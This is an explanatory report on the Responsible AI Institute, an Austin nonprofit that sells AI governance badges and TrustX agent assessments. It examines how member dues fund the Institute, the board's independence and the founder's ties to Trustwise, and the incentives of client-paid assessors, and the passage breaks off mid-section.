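# The Responsible AI Institute: funding, board and the independence of paid assessment

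## What is the Responsible AI Institute, and what does it sell?

The Responsible AI Institute is a nonprofit organisation in Austin, Texas, that helps companies govern their use of artificial intelligence and assesses how well they do it. For an annual fee, member companies get written guidance, places in working groups with other firms, and access to assessments of their own AI systems. A firm that passes an assessment receives a badge it can show to customers, regulators and its own board. The Institute is small. According to the nonprofit-data site Siviq, it reported 21 employees and income of about $1.7 million for the year ended August 2024 (fiscal 2024) on its Form 990, the annual return that most US tax-exempt organisations must file. Many of its members are far larger. The Institute's February 2025 press release, *From Policy to Practice*, lists Boston Consulting Group, AMD, KPMG,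 Chevron and Mastercard among them.

People in the field call this kind of checking assurance, and the Institute's material uses a few of their terms throughout. A third-party assessment is a check by a body that neither makes nor buys the thing being checked. Certification is a formal third-party statement that the thing meets a stated standard. Accreditation means that an outside authority vouches for the assessor's competence and impartiality. The Institute calls the mark it gives after an assessment a badge, and it now insists that a badge is not a certification.

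Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition that publishes guidance on AI, divides assurance into criteria, methods for applying them, and providers who do the work. The providers are either businesses that charge a fee or independent researchers. The Institute supplies the criteria and methods and also acts as the provider. It tells prospective members on its front page, "We are the standard-setter and the verifier."

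### Legal status and founding date

Charity Navigator, a charity-rating site, lists the Institute as a 501(c)(3) organisation under its full registered name, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Institute*. The label refers to a section of the US tax code. The purposes it covers include charitable, educational and scientific work and testing for public safety, according to the database of nonprofit returns run by the news organisation ProPublica. A 501(c)(3) pays no tax on income from its mission and has no owners who may take a profit. It may pay reasonable salaries, charge for services and run a surplus, so long as it keeps the surplus for its purposes.

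Nonprofit status limits who may take an organization's profit, but it does not stop a charity from taking money from the firms it assesses. The Institute booked its fiscal 2024 service contracts as income from its exempt purpose. It also qualifies as a public charity under a test that counts gifts and, within limits, membership fees and receipts from mission-related work. It reported that 98% of its support over five years met the test. Dues from a bank that the Institute assesses can therefore count as public support for tax purposes.

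The Institute dates its founding to 2016 on its front page, but its tax return lists 2019 as the year of formation, in Texas. It was called AI Global until 2021. When AI Global announced the name change, its chairman, Manoj Saxena, referred to work over "the past four years", which suggests a 2017 start. The Responsible AI Institute's *What's in a Name?*, a post on the same change, refers to "the past five years", which suggests 2016. Most likely, people worked under the AI Global name from 2016 or 2017 and set up the present legal entity in 2019. If so, both dates are defensible, but the "decade" of experience in the Institute's publicity includes some years before the nonprofit existed in its current form.

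### From a certification mark to badges

The Institute first planned a more ambitious product than the one it sells today. In late 2020 the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a research centre at the University of Toronto, announced that it would build a "globally recognized certification mark" for AI with AI Global, in collaboration with the World Economic Forum. Experts would first define the requirements. They would then design one framework for an accreditation body to validate the programme and another for independent auditors to assess AI systems against it, and test the result on real cases. The partners allowed 12 to 18 months for the work. Under this design, different people would have written and applied the standard, and an outside body would have reviewed the programme.

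A test version followed in 2021. AI Global said that more than 200 experts had helped build it, and that American Express, the health insurer Anthem, Deloitte and Ernst & Young were among the firms that helped design and pilot it. The organisation promised details of general availability "later this year". That June, now named the Responsible AI Institute, it was still presenting the plan in *Adopting Responsible AI in Practice* (2021), a set of slides posted by California's technology department. In October 2023 the Responsible AI Institute (2023) described itself as "building" a certification programme, and in its fiscal 2024 return it was still "establishing and building" the mark. The accredited version seems never to have reached the market.

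In February 2025 the Responsible AI Institute (2025) launched RAISE Pathways (short for Responsible AI Safety and Effectiveness), a programme of training, templates and maturity assessments with "achievement badges". By April the Responsible AI Institute (2025) was testing the badges in a limited trial. They drew on more than 1,100 controls (safeguards or practices that an assessor can look for), which the Institute had collected from 17 standards and guidelines.

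A company starts by rating itself on a self-guided platform. According to the Responsible AI Institute's *RAISE Pathways* page, the company earns a badge once it has implemented 70% of the badge's requirements, and it can then appear on a public registry. The Institute's *Verification Badges* page also lists compulsory training and a step of "independent verification". The Institute doesn't explain on either page how much of that step is examining evidence and how much is reviewing the company's own answers.

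Blackbaud, a client that makes software for charities and schools, earned two badges. Nunes reports in *Blackbaud Reinforces Its Responsible AI Approach With Independent Certifications* that one of them covered 74 controls from four frameworks. If the 70% rule applied to that badge and every control carried equal weight, meeting 52 of the 74 would have been enough. Blackbaud does not give its score, which may have been much higher. But a 70% pass mark allows gaps, and a customer who sees only the badge cannot tell where they are.

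In Blackbaud's post, Nunes calls the badges "certifications" and the first in a series of "accreditations". In early December 2026, the Institute's front page said, "We issue badges, not certifications," and added that it is "not a compliance auditor". Blackbaud's choice of word is hard to fault, though, because the Institute uses it too. Its page on the badges describes RAISE Pathways as a "certification program" with four "certification levels", and its *Who We Are* page lists "certifications" among the things it provides.

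### How a TrustX assessment works

RAISE Pathways mainly covers a company's governance as a whole. TrustX is the Institute's programme for individual AI systems, especially agents, which are software that can act (by sending a payment, for instance) as well as answer questions. TrustX began in British health care. The Responsible AI Institute's *New national Agentic AI initiative launched for health and care* (2025) announced TrustX Health in December 2025 with the University of Cambridge's Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence Lab, the think tank The King's Fund and a regional health innovation body.

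The main expansion came in 2026. In June the Responsible AI Institute (2026) launched TrustX for Finance, which combines a bank-led working group with a sandbox, a closed environment where banks can test agents before customers encounter them. In November the Responsible AI Institute (2026) opened the TrustX Assurance Lab, which it calls an "independent, vendor-neutral environment". According to a summary on its website, beneath the older post *Trustible Joins the RAI Institute*, the Lab tests whether agents stay within defined boundaries and produces evidence for companies deciding whether to deploy them.

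The Responsible AI Institute describes a four-step assessment on its TrustX page. The system being assessed might be an agent that approves claims, the example the Institute chose for a live demonstration in its autumn conference programme.

1. **Classify risk.** The assessor asks what the agent does, what it can decide and what happens if it gets a decision wrong. In the finance version a model with 12 dimensions, including autonomy, authority and access to data, produces a risk tier. An agent that pays claims by itself would presumably land in a higher tier than one that drafts a recommendation for a clerk.
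2. **Determine controls.** The tier and the type of work decide which safeguards the agent needs. For a claims agent these might include a payment limit and human sign-off above it. The Institute has a library of more than 1,700 controls and maps TrustX to outside frameworks such as the EU AI Act, the US government's AI Risk Management Framework and ISO 42001, the international standard for AI management systems.
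3. **Validate with evidence.** The Institute checks whether the controls "actually exist and work".
4. **Issue a badge.** The badge is, in the Institute's words, "third-party proof".

The Responsible AI Institute's conference programme, *RAISE 2026*, instead lists six steps: identify, classify, control, test, verify and improve. The substance is similar, but testing is a separate step.

The third step matters most, but the Institute explains it least. Its TrustX page describes the method in one sentence, which states that the Institute independently confirms accountability, oversight and readiness for audit. The Institute does not specify there who does the checking, or whether they run the agent or read documents about it. For finance, it also promises that the agent's behaviour will be observed in the sandbox, including under attack. For the fourth step, the Institute claims that "Your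 regulator recognizes it", but it names no regulator there that has done so.

At the end, the client receives the badge, a trust score, a file of evidence for auditors and regulators, and reports that compare its systems with other, anonymised systems.

### What outsiders can see

The criteria are partly public. The Responsible AI Institute's *TrustX for Finance* page lists what is free: the 12-dimension risk model, the scoring logic, basic mappings to the major standards and some sample controls. The full control libraries are for members, and the versions tuned to banking are for members of the finance working group. An outsider can therefore see how an agent gets its risk tier but not the complete list of controls it must then satisfy. This is still more openness than the Institute emphasised in spring 2026, when it introduced TrustX as "our proprietary framework".

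The Responsible AI Institute tells banks that corporate membership starts at $50,000 a year, and TrustX is open only to members. In mid-2026 the Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* described three membership tiers. The middle tier included TrustX for up to two agents, and the top tier covered a whole portfolio. It gave no price for the higher tiers or for a single assessment. Companies buy a subscription that includes assessments rather than paying for a one-off assessment.

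The registry lists only successes. The Institute reserves the right to revoke a badge, after notice and a chance to fix the problem, but its pages on the badges and on TrustX include no list of withdrawn badges and no count of firms that tried and fell short. A badge is informative to the extent that weak applicants do not get it, and outsiders cannot judge how often that happens without a failure rate. A low rate would not prove that the assessments are lax, since firms may fix their gaps along the way or give up before the end, but it would give customers some evidence.

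### Membership and licensing

The Institute reports 3,200 members on its front page, but individuals join free. If all of them paid the corporate minimum, the Institute would take in $160 million a year, roughly ninety times its total income in fiscal 2024, so the paying companies must be a small minority. Those companies get access to the working groups, the full library and the assurance programmes. They also get publicity: joint research, webinars and what the Institute calls visibility that "owned channels cannot buy".

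Some members can help shape the standards. An earlier version of the Responsible AI Institute's *Membership* page offered companies in the top tier the chance to chair and sponsor working groups and to "influence sector-specific governance". In TrustX for Finance, participating institutions are to vote, "at charter", on what becomes standard. A NatWest executive chairs the initiative, and a U.S. Bank executive chairs its first working group. Industry helps write standards in most fields, and people who run payment systems know things that outsiders do not. It is less common for the same organisation to then verify its members against those standards. The Institute calls itself "member-driven", but on its fiscal 2024 return it reported no members with the power to elect its board.

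The Institute is less involved in the work under its Partner tier. According to the Responsible AI Institute's current *Membership* page, organisations in this tier, including consultancies, can license parts of TrustX as an add-on and deliver the engagements themselves "under the RAI Institute standard". This option is "available now", while a second, in which the Institute reviews and confirms the partner's work, is "in development". For now, a consultancy can therefore sell a client work that uses the Institute's framework without the Institute confirming the outcome. However, another of the Institute's pages already lists confirmed assurance among the services partners can offer.

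On the same page, the Institute contrasts itself with "vendors and consultants with something to sell" and claims "no commercial stake in your AI systems". Taken literally, the second claim covers only the client's systems, and an assessor that does not sell AI products has one fewer reason than a software vendor to judge them too favourably. The contrast with vendors and consultants is harder to accept from an organisation that sells memberships and licences. The Institute also says on its front page that it has "no consulting practice to feed", yet it offers to help banks define their controls and build documentation that will stand up to audit, and it offers the same banks independent verification.

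The Institute's showcase for banks also does not clearly separate verification from advice. A large British bank, which the Institute does not name, engaged it to verify a generative AI system for customer service. The Institute lists a 38% cut in the total cost of ownership and a 66% cut in carbon intensity among the achievements. It may only have checked these figures, or its advice may have led to the cuts. The Responsible AI Institute's *Frequently asked questions* of April 2025 includes verification of cost and environmental impact among its services, but the write-up is too short to tell which happened here.

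## Where does the Institute's money come from?

Most of the Institute's money comes from the organisations that join it. In fiscal 2024, membership dues made up 89% of its income, work for paying clients 6%, and gifts about 5%.

These figures come from the Institute's Form 990s, which Siviq reproduces line by line. The returns are the best evidence available because the Institute has to file one every year using the same categories. However, they are self-reported, since an accountant prepares them from the Institute's own books. According to Charity Navigator, the Institute does not post its tax form on its website, though it states on the return that it will supply financial information on request.

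| Income | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership dues | $325,350 (28%) | $911,570 (80%) | $1,548,984 (89%) | $2,785,904 (69%) |
| Service contracts | $836,623 (72%) | $133,471 (12%) | $112,042 (6%) | $1,082,136 (27%) |
| Gifts | $1,365 (0.1%) | $92,078 (8%) | $81,549 (5%) | $174,992 (4%) |
| Other | $0 | $0 | $1,275 (0.1%) | $1,275 (0.03%) |
| **Total** | **$1,163,338** | **$1,137,119** | **$1,743,850** | **$4,044,307** |

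Over the three years, dues and contracts together supplied about 96% of the Institute's income.

The return for fiscal 2025 was due in January 2026, or in July with the usual extension, but no copy seems to be public. The latest revenue figure in AI Magazine's *Top 10* (2026), which came out in May, is the fiscal 2024 total. The gap may mean little, since the IRS (the US tax authority) received the fiscal 2022 return in February 2024, more than 17 months after that year ended, according to the nonprofit-data site Cause IQ. But every income figure here predates both RAISE Pathways and TrustX, and how much the badges bring in is still unknown.

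### From gifts to contracts to dues

The Institute has changed its main source of income twice. In fiscal 2020 it took in $207,834, apparently all in gifts. In fiscal 2021 it took in $614,110, probably about $426,000 of it in gifts and most of the rest in dues. The split for both years is approximate because it comes from summary figures on the fiscal 2022 return, which Siviq also reproduces.

Contracts then became the main source of income, at 72% in fiscal 2022. A year later contract income had fallen by 84% and dues had nearly tripled, while total income barely moved. The Institute may have begun to sell as membership what it had previously sold as projects, in which case much of the change is only in how the income was labelled. But some of the work also seems to have ended. Siviq's copy of the fiscal 2023 return shows that the Institute's spending on outside labour and projects for its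 programmes fell from $608,097 to $334,548 that year.

The Institute does not name its contract clients on the returns. It describes the income only as "Service Contracts" and gives an industry code for computer services. The $836,623 could have come from one government department or a dozen companies, and it may or may not have included fees for assessments. The dues line combines fees from members whose AI systems the Institute assessed with fees from members who only wanted the working groups, so it does not show how much the assessed firms paid.

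### Why fees count as "public support"

Most of the Institute's income in fiscal 2023 came from membership dues, which totaled $911,570. Form 990 groups dues with contributions, so the charity-data site Cause IQ includes them in the $1,003,648, or 88% of income, that it lists as "total grants, contributions, etc." Readers could easily mistake that total for donations.

Under the form's instructions, the dues line is for payments that mainly support the nonprofit, while payments made in return for benefits of similar value should be reported as service income. Companies that get assessments, templates and publicity for their annual fee are at least partly paying for those benefits, so the Institute's dues are probably closer to sales than their place on the dues line suggests.

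The 98% "public support" that the Institute reported for fiscal 2024 counts fees as well as gifts, but not investment income or money from insiders. A test based on this figure separates public charities from private foundations, which typically depend on one family or company. A nonprofit passes if public support makes up more than a third of its total support over five years.

For the five years to August 2024, the Institute counted $4,855,809 of qualifying income. It subtracted $80,000 that the test disallows and divided the result by total support of $4,866,251, which gives 98.14%. All of the $80,000 dates from fiscal 2021, and $55,000 of it came from "disqualified persons", a tax term for insiders such as managers, major donors, and their families and companies. The term does not imply wrongdoing, and the Institute did not have to name these insiders publicly.

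Dues and contracts both count toward the 98%, so the Institute could reach that figure even if almost all its income came from fees. If only gifts are counted, the five-year share drops to about 17%, and most of those gifts date from fiscal 2020 and 2021.

### A thin cushion

An assessor with savings can afford to lose a customer, but the Institute had almost no savings at the end of fiscal 2022. It had spent $178,598 more than it took in that year, which left net assets (what it owned minus what it owed) of $11,102, enough for about three days of spending. Surpluses in the next two years raised net assets to $70,178 and then to $211,019. By August 2024 the Institute had enough to cover about seven weeks of spending.

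Even seven weeks may be an overestimate, because the Institute keeps its books on a cash basis and counts a year's dues when they arrive. If a member paid in August 2024, the whole fee went into that year's income, although the Institute still owed the member nearly a year of services.

The Institute's costs are also hard to cut quickly. Pay and benefits made up 65% of spending in fiscal 2024, and the number of employees had grown from 6 to 21 in two years.

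The $50,000 minimum that the Institute now quotes to banks gives a rough idea of what losing members would do. It may not have applied in fiscal 2024, but suppose that it did:

- Losing one member at that price would have cost about 3% of income.
- Losing three would have turned the year's $140,841 surplus into a small loss.
- Losing seven, with no replacements and no cuts, would have left less than $2,000 in reserve after a year.

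At $50,000 each, the year's dues would represent only about 31 memberships. The Institute could lose one ordinary member without much damage, but it could be in serious trouble if a group of dissatisfied members left. Losing a member that paid several times the minimum would matter much more, but the returns don't break down dues by member. Other industries offer better evidence than the Institute's accounts on how this kind of payment affects an assessor's judgement.

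### What the Institute has said about its funding

The Institute has usually emphasised membership when describing its funding. Under its earlier name, AI Global, it told prospective members that it was "member-driven" and relied on their support, though gifts probably brought in more than dues at the time. Around early 2024 it said its money came primarily from the annual fees of "corporations, technology solution providers, and individuals", which fits the fiscal 2024 return well. By early 2025 it was describing a wider mix that included private foundations and partnerships, some of them with AI vendors.

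The Responsible AI Institute no longer answers a question about funding in its 2026 FAQ, and it doesn't explain its funding on its front page either.

The Responsible AI Institute's *Practical support for responsible AI governance* page promises "No vendor agenda". The Institute does take money from vendors, however. Its dues-paying members include AMD, which makes AI chips, and HCLTech, which sells AI services. An organisation can accept a vendor's dues without promoting its products, and there is no evidence that the Institute promotes its members' products.

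### The matching grant and other gifts

In February 2025 the Institute announced that private foundations had pledged a matching grant for RAISE Pathways. The donor of a matching grant typically gives in proportion to what the recipient raises elsewhere. The Institute named neither the foundations nor the amount, but promised details "later this year". It also said that foundations would pay for scholarships, hackathons and long-term internships.

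The Responsible AI Institute did not mention the pledge when it described RAISE Pathways at length that April, and it did not follow up in the press releases on its *News, Blog & More* page later that spring. No announcement since then seems to have named a donor or a sum. The foundations may have paid without publicity, or the Institute may never have raised the matching money.

If the grant arrived by August 2025, the fiscal 2025 return should show gifts well above the $80,000 to $90,000 of the two previous years. The public version won't identify the donors, because the IRS withholds their names. The foundations' own returns are a better place to find them, since US foundations have to list the grants they make.

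Cause IQ lists two earlier grants to the Institute. The larger was $90,000 from the Ayco Charitable Foundation. Cause IQ gives no date for it, but of the three years in the table, only fiscal 2023 had enough gifts to include it. If the Institute received it that year, it made up all but about $2,000 of the year's gifts. Ayco manages donor-advised funds, accounts from which individual donors recommend grants, so its name does not show whose money this was.

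The other grant, $10,958, came from the Saxena Foundation, which shares a surname with the Institute's founder and chairman, Manoj Saxena. Cause IQ recorded it in September 2021, early in the Institute's history. It was a little over 1% of the Institute's income for fiscal 2020 and 2021 combined.

### Membership prices and event sponsors

The Institute doesn't publish a price list. *Join Visionary Leaders*, an older membership page, offered three tiers without prices. The Institute still listed its tiers without prices in mid-2026, and it now helps companies choose one during a 30-minute call. The only public corporate figure is the $50,000 minimum for banks. That minimum may not apply to everyone, since the Institute said in April 2025 that it was planning tiers for startups and smaller firms. Individuals pay nothing, according to the Institute's *Individual Membership* page, so today's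 dues must come from organisations.

Some other AI membership bodies publish their prices. The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) charges its largest backers $370,000 and its silver members between $10,000 and $95,000 depending on headcount, with discounts for firms that already belong to its parent, the Linux Foundation. The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and research institutions, charges $75,000 for the "anchor" tier of its industry association. If the Institute published a similar list, an outsider could estimate how many firms pay and how much extra a member pays for a tier that includes TrustX.

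Sponsorship is harder still to trace, because Form 990 has no separate line for it. Depending on the terms, the Institute could record a sponsor's payment as a gift, dues or contract income, and in-kind help might not appear as income at all. The AI Summit New York, a trade conference, hosted the Institute's 2022 event alongside its own, and the Institute thanked the summit's organisers for helping to plan and run it. In 2025 the Institute partnered with the summit's London counterpart and offered its followers 75% off some passes. The Institute disclosed no payment in either case.

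The Responsible AI Institute published neither a sponsor list nor a ticket price for its October 2026 conference, but in the programme it announced "U.S. Bank funded fellows" at Imperial College, Cambridge and Stanford as part of its research partnerships. A U.S. Bank executive chairs the first TrustX for Finance working group, and the bank was also due to help lead the session where members would vote on the Institute's priorities for 2027. The bank is therefore both a funder and a participant, though nothing public suggests that this has affected an assessment. The Institute does not say whether the bank pays the universities directly. If the money passes through the Institute, it will appear on a later return only as part of a larger total, not identified as U.S. Bank's.

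## Who sits on the Institute's board, and what other interests do they have?

The Institute had six voting board members in fiscal 2024 and counted four of them as independent. Its founder and chairman, Manoj Saxena, also founded Trustwise, an AI safety company that the Institute has paid for services. Most of the other members are harder to identify because the Institute's returns list fewer people than the board has seats.

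| | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting board members | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Counted as independent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Officers and directors named | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Saxena's reported weekly hours | 0 | 20 | 40 |
| Saxena's pay and benefits | $0 | $0 | $58,765 |
| Officer who signed the return | Carla Edwards | Saxena | Saxena |

These figures come from Siviq's copies of the returns. Saxena's $58,765 consists of $55,209 in pay and $3,556 in other compensation. Nonprofits report officers' pay by calendar year on Form 990, so the amount should cover 2023.

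### What counts as independent

Under the form's instructions, a board member counts as independent only if the nonprofit does not pay them as an officer or employee, or pay them more than $10,000 a year for other work. The nonprofit must also have had no dealings with the member, their family or a company they control that were large enough to report. Similar limits apply to pay and dealings involving organisations related to the nonprofit.

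These conditions all concern ties to the nonprofit itself, so a board member whose only tie is working for a company that pays the nonprofit can count as independent. AMD, for example, pays dues and has earned one of the Institute's governance badges. An AMD executive could join the board and vote on how the badges work while still counting as independent. There is no sign that one has, but readers could not tell from the Institute's count of independent members.

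Saxena was unpaid in fiscal 2022, but Siviq's copy of that year's return shows a $284 reimbursement that the Institute recorded as a loan to its "Board Chair". Under a literal reading of the independence rules, the $284 would stop Saxena from counting as independent that year, although a board member whose employer paid a $50,000 membership fee would not be disqualified by it.

The Institute reported that four of its six voting board members were independent in fiscal 2023, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the return. According to Siviq's copy, the Institute also reported a payment in which Saxena, vice president Matt Sanchez and secretary Carla Edwards all had an interest, and called them "Board Members". That payment should rule out all three as independent. If they all had votes, at most three of the six members could have been independent. Perhaps one of them had no vote, or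 whoever filled in the form used "Board Members" loosely.

### Who has held the seats

A nonprofit is supposed to list every current director on Form 990, paid or unpaid. The Institute listed only three or four people a year, some of them staff, and gave only Saxena the title of director. None of the people it named in fiscal 2022 or 2023 seems to meet the test for independence, so all four independent members probably went unnamed in both years. In fiscal 2024 Sanchez, who was unpaid, may have been one of the four, but the other three must have been people the Institute did not name.

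The Institute's press releases show that companies have been close to its leadership from the start. The Responsible AI Institute (2022) listed its founders as the University of Texas at Austin, the insurers USAA and Anthem, the AI company CognitiveScale, and the Saxena Foundation. In May 2021 the Responsible AI Institute announced that Miriam Vogel, the head of the nonprofit EqualAI, had joined its executive board. It also named a separate advisory board with members from American Express, Ernst & Young, IBM, Microsoft and the design firm argodesign. American Express and Ernst & Young were therefore advising the Institute while also helping to pilot its planned certification. Advisers do not normally vote, and outside experts can be expected to have other employers, but the Form 990 count would not include any of these ties.

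Seth Dobrin, who was one of those advisers while at IBM, joined the board of directors in November 2022. Ashley Casovan stayed on the governing board after stepping down as executive director in October 2023, according to the Responsible AI Institute (2023).

The Responsible AI Institute added Avivah Litan, Cameron Davies and Suraj Srinivasan, a professor at Harvard Business School, to its governing board around September 2026. It said they brought expertise in AI risk and assurance, large-scale deployment and board accountability. These three newest members could considerably change a board of about six. They joined two years after the period covered by the latest public return, so the figure of four independent members may well be out of date.

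### Saxena and the executives

Saxena has been the main source of continuity. He chaired the organisation when it was still called AI Global, and he signed its fiscal 2024 return as president in July 2025. Earlier, from 2011 to 2014, he was the first general manager of IBM's Watson software division.

The top staff job under him has changed hands more often, including twice in about seven months. Casovan had led the staff for about four years when Var Shankar, who ran the policy and delivery team, took over in October 2023. Shankar left in May 2024, and the Responsible AI Institute (2024) appointed Jeff Easley, who had worked at Goldman Sachs, USAA and PwC, as general manager.

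Dobrin's position is less clear. The Institute announced Dobrin as its president in November 2022, but listed Saxena as president on all three returns. On the fiscal 2024 return it listed Dobrin as executive director, a job that Casovan and then Shankar held according to its press releases. The Institute may have used titles loosely, but its returns and press releases conflict on who was in charge of the staff.

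Saxena's reported hours rose from none to full time over the same period, so by fiscal 2024 he was both chairing the board and working under it as an officer. Small nonprofits often depend on their founders in this way. But a board is supposed to supervise the officers, which is harder when one of them is its chairman. The Institute's paying members don't elect the board, so any check on Saxena has to come mainly from the other directors.

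There is little reason to think Saxena did it for the salary. His $55,209 was less than half Dobrin's $121,223, although the Institute reported a 40-hour week for both. Casovan had received $250,909, according to the fiscal 2022 return. Saxena's interests outside the Institute are more relevant to its independence than his pay.

### Trustwise

AI Data Analytics Network's *Manoj Saxena*, a conference biography, describes Trustwise as "an AI safety startup" that Saxena founded. Another biography, MultimodalAI's *Manoj Saxena*, lists him as Trustwise's founder and chairman and as an investor in generative AI, but doesn't name his other investments. The Institute's work could affect a company like Trustwise, for example by requiring companies to have a certain safeguard and so creating demand for whoever sells it.

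In fiscal 2023 the Institute paid Trustwise $14,400 for "program services", about 1.3% of its spending that year. It also paid $12,652 to RAII Canada, the payment in which Saxena, Sanchez and Edwards all had an interest. RAII Canada may be a sister organisation, since the Institute has abbreviated its own name to "RAII". Both payments went from the Institute to a related party, and neither is evidence that anyone paid for a favourable assessment.

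The sums are small, and the Institute disclosed them, as the rules require. But it gave no details of what Trustwise did for the $14,400, so outsiders cannot tell whether the price was fair or whether the work was related to assessing members.

The Institute reported no business dealings with insiders or their companies in fiscal 2024. That makes a large payment to Trustwise unlikely, but it does not rule out another small one. Under the form's instructions, a nonprofit generally has to report a single deal with an insider's company only if payments exceed $10,000 or 1% of its revenue, whichever is greater. A separate limit of $100,000 applies to all payments to the same party in a year. The Institute's 1% threshold rose from about $11,400 in fiscal 2023 to about $17,400 in fiscal 2024, so it could have paid Trustwise $14,400 again for one job without having to report it, though there is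 no evidence that it did.

The similar names are not evidence that TrustX and Trustwise are connected. On its page about TrustX for Finance, the Responsible AI Institute describes the programme's five components and lists the outside frameworks behind them. It does not mention Trustwise there or say whose software runs the sandbox, where the planned tests include checking whether an agent's behaviour drifts over time.

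The Institute invites technology companies to run their tools in the sandbox as "technical partners" and offers them "recognized standing with regulated buyers". Any company that sells AI safety software to banks, including Trustwise and its competitors, would have reason to want that standing. The Institute calls itself "vendor-neutral". It could make that claim much easier to check by listing the vendors involved and stating whether Saxena takes part in decisions about them.

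### The secretary's other jobs

Carla Edwards, the Institute's secretary and operations director, also works for Saxena as an executive assistant and for several organisations that Saxena owns. The Institute disclosed this on its returns for fiscal 2023 and 2024. It reported no such relationship for fiscal 2022, so either the arrangement began later or the Institute left it out.

Edwards also keeps the Institute's books. A founder may reasonably want a trusted colleague to do this, and sharing an employee can save a small organisation money. But someone whose other wages come from the chairman may find it harder to question the chairman's expenses, or an invoice from a company like Trustwise. The Institute reported no significant misuse of its assets in any of the three years, but this arrangement would make an outside check on the accounts more useful than usual.

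### NatWest and the finance programme

Companies can also influence the Institute without a seat on its board. Paul Dongha, NatWest's head of responsible AI, and Samuel Assefa of U.S. Bank lead the TrustX finance programme. Both banks are founding members and are contributing cases from AI systems they are already building.

Financial institutions that join the working group see draft standards early and get what the Institute calls "a pathway to TrustX Autonomous Finance verification". A bank could therefore supply examples used to develop the criteria and later apply for verification against them. It would then have an interest in criteria that its own systems can meet. How much this matters depends on who makes the final decisions about the standard and each result, which the Institute does not explain on the programme's page.

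No public evidence shows that NatWest has received a TrustX badge or that its role has affected an assessment. The Form 990 test does not apply to the arrangement, because chairing a programme does not make someone a voting board member.

### Policies and audits

The Institute reports most of the safeguards listed on Form 990. It has policies on conflicts of interest, whistleblowing and document retention. It requires officers and directors to disclose possible conflicts every year, keeps minutes of board meetings and gives the board a copy of the return before filing it. Tax law does not require most of these policies, so they count in the Institute's favour. But the form records them mostly as yes-or-no answers, which don't show whether the board enforces them.

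The Institute's conflict-of-interest policy may follow the sample that the IRS offers to charities. The Institute writes that it reviews pay to make sure it is reasonable and "based on competent survey information", a phrase that also appears in the sample. If the Institute adopted that sample, its policy is broader than the independence test. Under the sample, a director whose employer has a deal with the charity must disclose the interest, and a director with a conflict leaves the room while the others discuss the deal and vote. These rules would cover a director who works for a paying member.

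Even so, the sample policy covers the board's decisions on transactions. It would not necessarily stop a director from speaking to the staff assessing the director's employer. An assessor needs a rule for that too, and the Institute may have one, but it isn't on the returns.

No independent accountant audited the Institute's accounts in any of the three years, or carried out a review, which is a more limited check. An outside accountant prepared the returns, which involves much less checking than an audit. Charity Navigator gives the Institute 0% for financial statements, but full marks for its records policy and for having no significant diversion of assets. Many nonprofits of this size do without an audit, which can be expensive for them, and the Institute reported no federal grants that required one. The lack of an audit is still awkward for an organisation that tells other companies to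 have their claims independently verified.

The Institute states on its returns that anyone can also ask for its governing documents and conflict-of-interest policy. The conflict policy would be more useful, because it should show whether directors must step aside when the Institute deals with their employers, and whether Saxena must do so when it deals with Trustwise.

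## What happens when an assessor is paid by the firms it assesses?

An assessor paid by its clients has a reason to be lenient, and some assessors are. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that auditors wrongly reported pollution as within the legal limit in 29% of audits. When the researchers changed who chose and paid the auditors, and had others recheck the readings, false passes fell by 80%. But client payment doesn't always lead to bad assessments. Clients have paid financial auditors and product certifiers for decades, and how well this works depends largely on how much an assessor stands to lose by giving a false pass.

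### Why leniency can pay

Under the client-pays model, a firm chooses its assessor, pays the fee and can go elsewhere next time. Suppose an assessor finds that a client falls short. If it fails the client, there is a chance *q* that it loses future fees worth *F*. If it passes the client anyway, there is a chance *p* that someone finds out, which would cost the assessor *L* in lawsuits, fines and lost business. On money alone, the false pass is the better choice when

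*q* × *F* > *p* × *L*

If a client worth $50,000 has a 50% chance of leaving after it fails an assessment, failing it costs the assessor $25,000 on average. If only one false pass in fifty is discovered, each discovery must cost the assessor more than $1.25 million for honest assessment to be more profitable.

These numbers are invented, and plenty of assessors would refuse to pass a bad system at any price. But bias can also be unintentional. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The formula is mainly useful for showing what could help: making it harder for the client to leave, making false passes easier to discover, or increasing the penalty for them.

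### Losing clients, giving advice and writing the standard

The most obvious pressure is the fear of losing a client. Some professions limit it by capping the share of an assessor's annual fees that may come from one client, typically at 10% or 15%, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the companies that build the most advanced AI. The Institute gets most of its income from dues, but in fiscal 2024 a single member would have had to pay about $166,000 to reach 10%. A cap doesn't remove the pressure, because an assessor with a reputation for strictness may also lose clients that it never failed.

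An assessor can also depend on a client for things other than money. Brundage and colleagues point out that AI evaluators need companies to give them access to future models, so even an evaluator that takes no fee may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings.

A different problem arises when an assessor also advises the client. If it helped design the safeguards, failing them means admitting that its own advice was poor. In 2003, US regulators restricted the other services that financial auditors may sell to the companies they audit. The Institute offers banks both advice and verification.

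An assessor that writes its own standard can be lenient without issuing false passes, by making the standard easy to meet. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, described this at TRUSTe, which sold privacy seals to websites. Some of TRUSTe's rules repeated what US law or the credit card networks already required. Rechecking individual results would not reveal this problem, since every site might meet the standard. The Institute both sets the standard and verifies compliance with it. The people who wrote a standard probably understand it best, but they also gain the most if it sells.

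### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat's High Court introduced third-party pollution audits in 1996 because ordinary inspections seemed to be failing. Each year, plants with high pollution potential had to hire an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured emissions and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

Auditors faced little checking in practice, though the rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and no audit firm could work for the same plant for more than three years in a row. Auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their licence. But auditors and plants told the researchers that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors were presumably not taking all of them.

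Duflo and colleagues ran their trial over two years with the state regulator. It covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions, and they randomly moved half of the plants to a new system:

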